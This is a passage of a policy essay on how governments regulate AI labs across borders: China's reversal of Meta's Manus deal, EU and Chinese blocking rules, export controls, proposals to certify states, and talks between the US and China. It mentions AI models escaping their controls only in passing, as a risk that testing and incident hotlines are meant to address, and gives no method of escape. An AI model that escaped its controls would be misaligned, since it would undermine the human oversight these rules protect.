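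The legal basis for the order was China's rules for the security review of foreign investment, in force since 2021. They cover "indirect" investment that gives a foreigner actual control of a business in important information technology or other key technologies, and they allow the authorities to reverse a completed deal. Decisions are final and cannot be appealed to a court. *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a memorandum by the law firm O'Melveny, points out that controls on technology exports and data transfers do not let officials unwind a change of ownership. It describes the order as the first under the security review rules to undo a completed deal.

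It is less clear how this counted as investment in China, since Meta had bought a Singaporean company. The order refers to the Manus "project" rather than a company. The Chambers analysis infers that the NDRC treated the Chinese research, the team and the later move as one continuous business, and notes that Xiao still held 28 per cent of the Beijing company in early 2025. This reading is plausible, but the NDRC has never confirmed it.

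Beijing's practical power is easier to see. The founders were in Beijing, and Meta earned about $18 billion from advertisers in China in 2024, although neither side has said that this money mattered. Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026) reports that Meta had cut its operational and data ties with Manus by June. In August, Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reported that the Chinese internet company Tencent and other earlier shareholders had bought Manus back. Manus said that month that it would delete data that certain users had created since 29 December, according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026).

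In October, after Meta's exit, Manus raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. It had reportedly considered a joint venture incorporated in China (AsiaOne, *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit*, 2026). The article does not name Benchmark, the American firm that led Manus's 2025 round, among the investors. No order can undo what Meta's engineers learned during the months when Meta owned Manus.

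### The case against holding on to labs

Founders can respond to such rules by starting somewhere else. Duncan Clark, chair of the consultancy BDA China, said founders now know that "if you start in China, you stay in China" (International Business Times UK, *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*). Deng's *Despite blocking Meta’s Manus deal, China says ‘door open’* reports that the NDRC has denied ever requiring technology companies to refuse foreign investment. But Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) explains that China's securities regulator is tightening the use of offshore parent companies by Chinese businesses that want to list abroad. A founder who expects to lose that option has a reason to leave before building anything valuable.

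American experience with section 7874 is milder. The section covers only companies that began as American, so a founder can avoid it by first incorporating in the Cayman Islands. Most American founders still choose Delaware, which investors know and often insist on. Founders would have even less reason to choose a foreign charter under the sample clauses, which also depend on where people work. Some might instead build the lab itself abroad, which costs far less for ten people with no computers than for an established lab. The clauses would therefore mainly deter labs that do not exist yet, and nobody could count how many started elsewhere because of them.

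The other objection is that a government can use the same powers to punish a company it dislikes. Redwood Research lists the misuse of government power among the reasons a lab might want to leave, and gives Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon as an example. Under IEEPA, the officials such a lab was fleeing could freeze its bank accounts before any hearing. The Manus order shows how little explanation a government has to give when the law does not require one.

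This is a good reason to prefer rules like section 7874, which apply the same test to every company, over powers that an official can aim at a single company. Most of the sample paragraphs are rules of the first kind. The notice period is riskier because it gives a hostile administration the same warning as a careful one. Congress could require written reasons for any order made during the 60 days and let a judge review them quickly. It would also have to amend IEEPA, since otherwise a president could ignore the new procedure and act under IEEPA instead.

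## Dealing with other governments and with labs based elsewhere

Other governments may resist an American rule that applies to American labs operating in their countries. They can protest, forbid local companies to obey it, or help customers manage without American suppliers. Chinese labs pose a different problem, because most American rules do not cover them.

### Protests and the EU Blocking Statute

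Diplomatic protest has worked when allies acted together. In June 1982 President Reagan barred foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and foreign firms using American technology under licence, from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. The European Community said the measure violated international law. Britain forbade several companies to comply, and France ordered Dresser France, owned by a Texan company, to deliver its compressors. A Dutch court ordered Sensor, another American-owned firm, to fulfil its contract because a company formed under Dutch law was Dutch whoever owned it. The Commerce Department retaliated by cutting Dresser France off from American goods, but Reagan lifted the pipeline restrictions that November.

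The sample clause given earlier is less open to this objection because it puts the duties on the American parent, not the foreign subsidiary. Foreign governments would also be more likely to share its aim than they were to share the American aim in 1982, when they wanted the pipeline built.

A blocking statute goes further than a protest by making it illegal to obey certain foreign laws. The EU adopted one in 1996, after Congress penalised foreign companies that did business with Cuba, Iran or Libya. It forbids EU residents and companies formed in the EU to comply with the foreign laws on its list, and foreign judgments based on those laws have no effect in the EU. Anyone harmed by another person's compliance can sue for damages. A company that would suffer serious harm by disobeying a listed law can ask the European Commission for permission to obey it.

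The statute has helped the EU bargain with the United States more than it has kept European companies from complying with American sanctions. In 1998, after the EU had also complained to the World Trade Organization, the United States agreed to waive penalties against European companies. When President Trump restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU extended the statute to cover them, but large companies such as Total and Maersk still pulled out of Iran. Telekom Deutschland cancelled the phone contracts of the Iranian bank Melli in Hamburg. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that the statute's ban on complying with the sanctions applied even though no American official had told the company to cancel, but that the German court also had to weigh what the company stood to lose. Germany's maximum fine for breaking the ban was €500,000, while the Deutsche Telekom group earned about half its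 revenue in the United States.

The EU's list contains no American AI law, though the Commission could add one within a few months. The ban on complying with listed laws would then cover the Irish subsidiaries of OpenAI and Anthropic. Like Telekom Deutschland, they would probably disobey the ban because their parent companies have far more to lose in the United States. Still, it would give a lab that disliked an American order a respectable reason to delay complying.

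### China's rules against foreign jurisdiction

China's rules carry heavier penalties. On 2 May 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry ordered Chinese people and companies not to comply with American sanctions on five oil refiners accused of dealing in Iranian oil. The ministry acted under older blocking rules, but in April the State Council, China's cabinet, had published a much broader regulation, Decree 835.

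Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* describes how the decree works. Officials first decide whether a foreign measure is improper, considering whether it breaches international law, whether the foreign country has an appropriate link to the conduct, whether it harms China's interests, and any other factor they find relevant. Once they announce that a measure is improper, nobody may carry it out or help to do so. Officials can put foreign companies and individuals who promote the measure or take part in carrying it out on a "Malicious Entity List", then freeze their property in China, stop their trade or deport their staff. They can do the same to companies that a listed person controls. A Chinese company that loses money because someone obeyed the measure can sue for compensation in a Chinese court.

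A companion regulation, Decree 834, allows trade restrictions, investment bans and visa suspensions against foreign companies that disrupt supplies to Chinese ones, according to Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026). A chipmaker that stops deliveries on US government orders could be subject to these measures.

So far the justice ministry has used Decree 835 against the EU. Linklaters' *China new rules on supply chain security* dates the ministry's first finding to 15 May. It concerned the European Commission's investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. The second, on 19 August according to CMS's *State Council Decree 835*, concerned the Commission's inquiry into the online retailer JD.com, which wanted to buy the German chain Ceconomy. Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026) reports that nobody may comply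 with or assist that inquiry.

Both findings stopped a foreign regulator from collecting information, so China could respond the same way if an American or European safety agency asked DeepSeek for test results. But China does not object to extraterritorial rules in principle. CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026) notes that the decree is the first to affirm China's own jurisdiction over conduct abroad.

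### When a lab cannot obey both governments

American and European officials could unintentionally place conflicting legal demands on a lab. Suppose the Commission asked for a model's source code under the AI Act just after Commerce had issued an order like the June one for that model. The Commission's inspectors are foreign persons, so the lab could not show them the code without an American licence. The lab could be fined in Europe for refusing, and its executives could be imprisoned in the United States if it complied. The lab would obey Commerce and apply for a licence. Commerce could avoid the conflict by exempting allied regulators in its order.

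A conflict with China would be harder to settle. Suppose Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and the Commerce Secretary then ordered Alibaba to suspend a dangerous Qwen model. An American cloud company that knew of the order and kept serving the model for Alibaba could owe $10 million a day. If the Chinese justice ministry ruled the order improper, a company that withdrew the model could lose its property in China and face a lawsuit from Alibaba. A cloud company with little business in China would withdraw the model and accept the loss.

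Elon Musk would have more to lose because he controls xAI and also runs Tesla, which has a large factory in Shanghai. If Beijing put him on its list, it could extend the penalties to Tesla on the ground that he controls it. A home state that relies on the threat of punishing a company therefore has to consider how other governments could punish the same owner.

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, a state generally may not require someone to do in another country what that country forbids. This principle protects conduct in Shanghai or Dublin, but not a lab whose engineers could shut the model down from San Francisco. A safety statute could also let a lab apply for an exemption on the ground that foreign law forbids compliance, but the model should stay suspended while officials decide.

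### How other countries read the June order

Few foreign governments had to consider disobeying the June 2026 order, because Anthropic complied by taking Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline everywhere. Foreign complaints were instead about depending on American suppliers. *The Anthropic episode*, by the law professor Théodore Christakis, quotes French politicians from the far right to the radical left. Jordan Bardella urged support for Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." The member of parliament Philippe Latombe called the order a "kill switch" against Europe. A European Commission spokesperson said the order showed the need for more technological independence, but added that European measures should not discriminate against partners.

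Europe had already begun planning for that independence. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres. The June order made such spending easier to defend. Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, concludes that allied governments that build on American frontier AI now know that Washington can cut them off and leave them no meaningful recourse.

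Christakis disagrees with the claim that Washington aimed the order at Europe. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from all users, including Americans. When they decided to compel the company, the export rules were the strongest tool immediately available, and those rules distinguish between American and foreign persons. He finds no equally quick way to stop Americans using a model at home. The emergency powers act needs a foreign threat, the Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things, and no agency can recall AI software the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against a drug. He therefore thinks the order distinguished by nationality because the export rules do, not because Washington planned to exclude allies.

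Christakis's reading is convincing about the order of 12 June, since Americans lost the models too. It fits the partial restoration two weeks later less well, because only American companies and agencies got Mythos 5 back. Even if nobody meant to put Europe second, security teams at European banks and hospitals had to wait longer. Christakis himself says that the dependence is real, and he criticises the government for giving allies no notice.

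### Did the order drive customers to rivals?

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the order damaged trust in American AI and helped its competitors. The day after the order, the Chinese lab Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model under a licence that lets anyone download and run it, and advertised it as free of borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Japan's Sakana AI promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

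No lab can train a frontier model overnight, so these launches are evidence that rivals saw a chance to advertise, not that the order created the rivals. Graylin and Rosenwasser also note that Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have built national models on Qwen. Both did so by the end of 2025, well before the order.

Their best figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. Chinese open models handled under 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth came before June. Many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so OpenRouter's data leave out much of the market and probably over-represent developers looking for a low price. The figures show that customers have a ready alternative, but not how many left because of the order.

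Older export controls offer more support for the argument. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former under secretary of commerce for export administration, lists night-vision equipment, satellites, fast computers and encryption as cases in which strict controls encouraged foreign alternatives. After Congress tightened the rules on communications satellites in 1999, a European manufacturer marketed satellites that had no American parts and could be launched on Chinese rockets. That took years, and a customer can switch AI models much faster. Reinsch still does not conclude that weak controls are better, because leaked technology now matters more than it did when the United States had no close competitor.

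All these examples involve a government that cut off foreign buyers or threatened to. A law that required labs to test models before release would still give foreign customers the same product as Americans, though perhaps a few weeks later than without the law. Those customers would have little reason to leave, and some might prefer a tested model. The risk of losing customers is therefore an argument against orders that treat users differently by nationality, and against withdrawing models without notice or a published standard. It is a much weaker argument against safety requirements in general.

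### Chinese labs and open weights

The US government can limit a Chinese lab's access to chips and hosting, but it cannot otherwise stop the lab from building what it forbids American labs to build. Once a lab anywhere has published a model's weights, no government can recall every copy, so the lab's home state can prevent their spread only by stopping the lab before it publishes.

China already regulates its AI labs. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe a system that began with rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021 and now covers generative AI. A company must pass a security assessment and register its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering it to the public. Companies had done this for more than 700 models by the end of 2025. Providers are responsible for what their models produce and have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025. Officials can fine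 or suspend a company that breaks the rules.

These rules are mostly about content. A 2024 technical standard calls for companies to test their models with at least 2,000 questions on topics such as subversion, discrimination and privacy. The 2023 measures on generative AI exempt research and services that the public in China cannot use, so a lab that used a model only internally, or offered it only to foreigners, could fall outside them. A Chinese filing is therefore poor evidence that anyone has tested a model's ability to help with biological weapons or to escape its controls.

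Beijing could require such tests. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists ways Beijing can steer companies, including security reviews, state contracts and the allocation of computing power. According to the essay, a state takeover is unlikely because labs need talented engineers and freedom to experiment. China has the same kind of home-state power over DeepSeek as the United States has over OpenAI, and the Manus case showed that it will use that power on a company that has moved abroad.

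Estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones vary. Epoch AI put the gap at about seven months on average between 2023 and early 2026, while Graylin and Rosenwasser place the leading Chinese models at or near the frontier. Rostoum expects Chinese models, many of them with fewer safeguards, to match Fable 5 within months. These estimates all compare released models. American labs also have stronger unreleased models, so their actual lead may be longer.

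The length of the lag limits what a home-state rule can achieve. If an American lab keeps a dangerous ability behind safeguards and a downloadable model has the same ability seven months later, the rule gives defenders seven months to repair software or improve defences against disease. That time is especially valuable if the safeguarded model can help with the repairs. The lag also limits how long a home state can delay its labs without losing the lead. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would use up less than half of a seven-month lead, though the delays could add up if labs had to wait before every new model.

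### Certifying states instead of companies

A group of states could close part of this gap if each enforced common rules on its own labs. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, not companies. Member states would agree on minimum standards and write them into national law. One version would require government licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The organisation would audit whether each state had adopted the rules and could enforce them.

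Certified states would refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell them chips. Governments often fail to punish countries that break an agreement, because each hopes that others will bear the cost. Trager and colleagues propose to address this by making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a state that kept trading freely with uncertified states would risk losing its own certificate.

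The plan would avoid disputes over jurisdiction, since France would regulate Mistral and the United States would regulate OpenAI. It would also weaken a lab's reasons to leave. A lab that moved to another certified state would face the same minimum rules, and one that moved to an uncertified state would lose access to chips and customers in all the certified states.

Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control at a border than goods. A customs officer who opens a toy or a car cannot see which model wrote its code, and a company could download Qwen without telling anyone. They also warn that if one large market left, others might follow, and that powerful states could use inspections to learn rivals' secrets. To address the last problem, they propose that national regulators, not international inspectors, examine the most advanced labs.

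States would also have to agree on which models to cover. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that nearly all the governments it studied regulate the same four functions in similar terms. Of the seventeen that define general-purpose AI, only the EU and South Korea use a numerical threshold. The other fifteen define it by description or by the kind of content it produces. An auditor could not easily compare a state that licenses models above a set amount of training compute with one that regulates "generative AI".

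### What aviation supports

Civil aviation already works much as Trager and colleagues propose. Each state certifies its own airlines and aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well states do this but leaves other governments to act on the results. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also assesses countries itself and can restrict airlines from those that fall short. In 2021 it downgraded Mexico, and Mexican airlines could not add new US routes until the country passed in 2023. The United States got Mexico's government to improve its oversight without having to regulate Mexican airlines directly.

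This supports certifying states and shows that a country can audit a regulator without taking over its work. It also shows the danger of trusting a home state that is close to its industry. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX after delegating much of the work to Boeing. When a second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the model within a day, and most other countries did so before the FAA. If Washington certified US labs, other governments would want to be able to do some testing themselves.

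The comparison with aviation is weaker in other respects. An aircraft has to land where officials can stop it, and regulators have decades of accident reports from which to write standards. AI regulators have neither advantage. Governments also share an interest in safe aircraft because their own citizens fly on foreign airlines. They have an interest in safe AI too, but a government may think its lab will win an important race by testing less.

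### What shipping supports

Shipping shows what happens when owners can choose their home state. A ship's home state, called its flag state, is the country that registers it. Owners moved their ships to registries with low taxes and light rules, such as Panama and Liberia, and more than 70 per cent of the world's merchant fleet now sails under such flags.

Port states responded by inspecting foreign ships when they called. The Paris MoU, an arrangement among the maritime authorities of Canada and European countries, shares the results and ranks the flags. In 2025, 4.18 per cent of its inspections led to detention, and its members banned 19 ships (Paris MoU, 2026). The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) ranks Cameroon last, with 44 detentions in 138 inspections over three years. Ships under a badly ranked flag face more inspections, so owners have a reason to avoid it. Some open registries,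 including Liberia's, now have good reputations.

This supports combining home-state duties with checks by host states, as the EU does when it requires safety tests of any lab that sells there. It also suggests that published rankings of home states could influence where labs incorporate. An AI lab is less able than a shipowner to avoid strict rules this way, though, because registering in a lax state would not free it from the laws of the place where its computers are.

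However, a ship must enter a port to earn money, while a lab can use a model for research without offering it anywhere. Inspectors also cannot seize every copy of weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Even in shipping, a growing fleet avoids inspections. The insurer Allianz estimates that about 600 tankers, some 17 per cent of the world's total, carry mainly sanctioned oil under flags whose governments do little to control them. These tankers can operate because some states will buy their cargo, and some states would likewise welcome an uncertified model.

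### A coalition of democracies or a deal with China

Any certification scheme needs a policy on China. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that democracies form a coalition, share chips and chipmaking machines freely among themselves, and deny them to adversaries. Members would coordinate their rules on biological weapons, hacking and loss of control so that labs faced compatible standards, but each would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would grow by admitting countries less similar to its existing members if they met its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression.

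A small group of allies could start this before the whole world could agree on a treaty, and control of chips would give outsiders a strong reason to join. But the coalition would also serve American strategy, and Anthropic would gain if Chinese competitors had fewer chips. The Cairo Review's essay argues that when labs present safety and American leadership as one goal, Beijing will see safety standards as a way to exclude China. Chinese experts quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, already describe American calls for a slowdown as containment. The condition about repression would keep China out even if its labs passed every safety test.

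In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and his co-author Simon Goldstein propose pressuring China to join an agreement to pace AI development. They argue that Beijing will not accept an agreement that leaves China permanently in second place, so Washington has to be ready to threaten throttling, most obviously of China's access to American chips and rented computing power, to make a mutual deal the better choice for Beijing.

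*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, helps readers judge how strong that threat is. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with what Chinese companies could use, including chips they rent abroad.

| American policy | US lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if China's chip output grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
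| Let Chinese companies rent through American cloud providers | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls on chips, smuggling and renting | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

By these estimates, strict enforcement makes a large difference in 2027 whatever China does. By 2030 its effect depends on how many chips Chinese factories can make, so the threat of it is strongest in the next year or two. Beijing may also fear it less than the estimates suggest, since it has tried to support domestic chipmakers by discouraging its labs from buying H200 chips. China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, because it refines roughly 90 per cent of the world's supply. Rhodium Group expects fear of retaliation to keep Washington from committing fully to strict controls.

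Negotiations have produced little so far. Before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping slowdown unlikely but saw room for cooperation on the most dangerous risks in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*. The leaders extended their trade truce by two months and agreed on an "incident line" for AI emergencies, according to García Herrero's *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026). In November, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on rented chips days before Trump left for another meeting with Xi in Shenzhen.

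An incident line would let the American and Chinese governments warn each other about an escaped model. A pacing deal would need much more, because each government would have to check that the other was restraining its labs. American officials cannot inspect a data centre in Hangzhou without permission, and Decree 835 lets Beijing forbid Chinese labs to answer questions from Washington. The deal itself would therefore have to provide for inspections.
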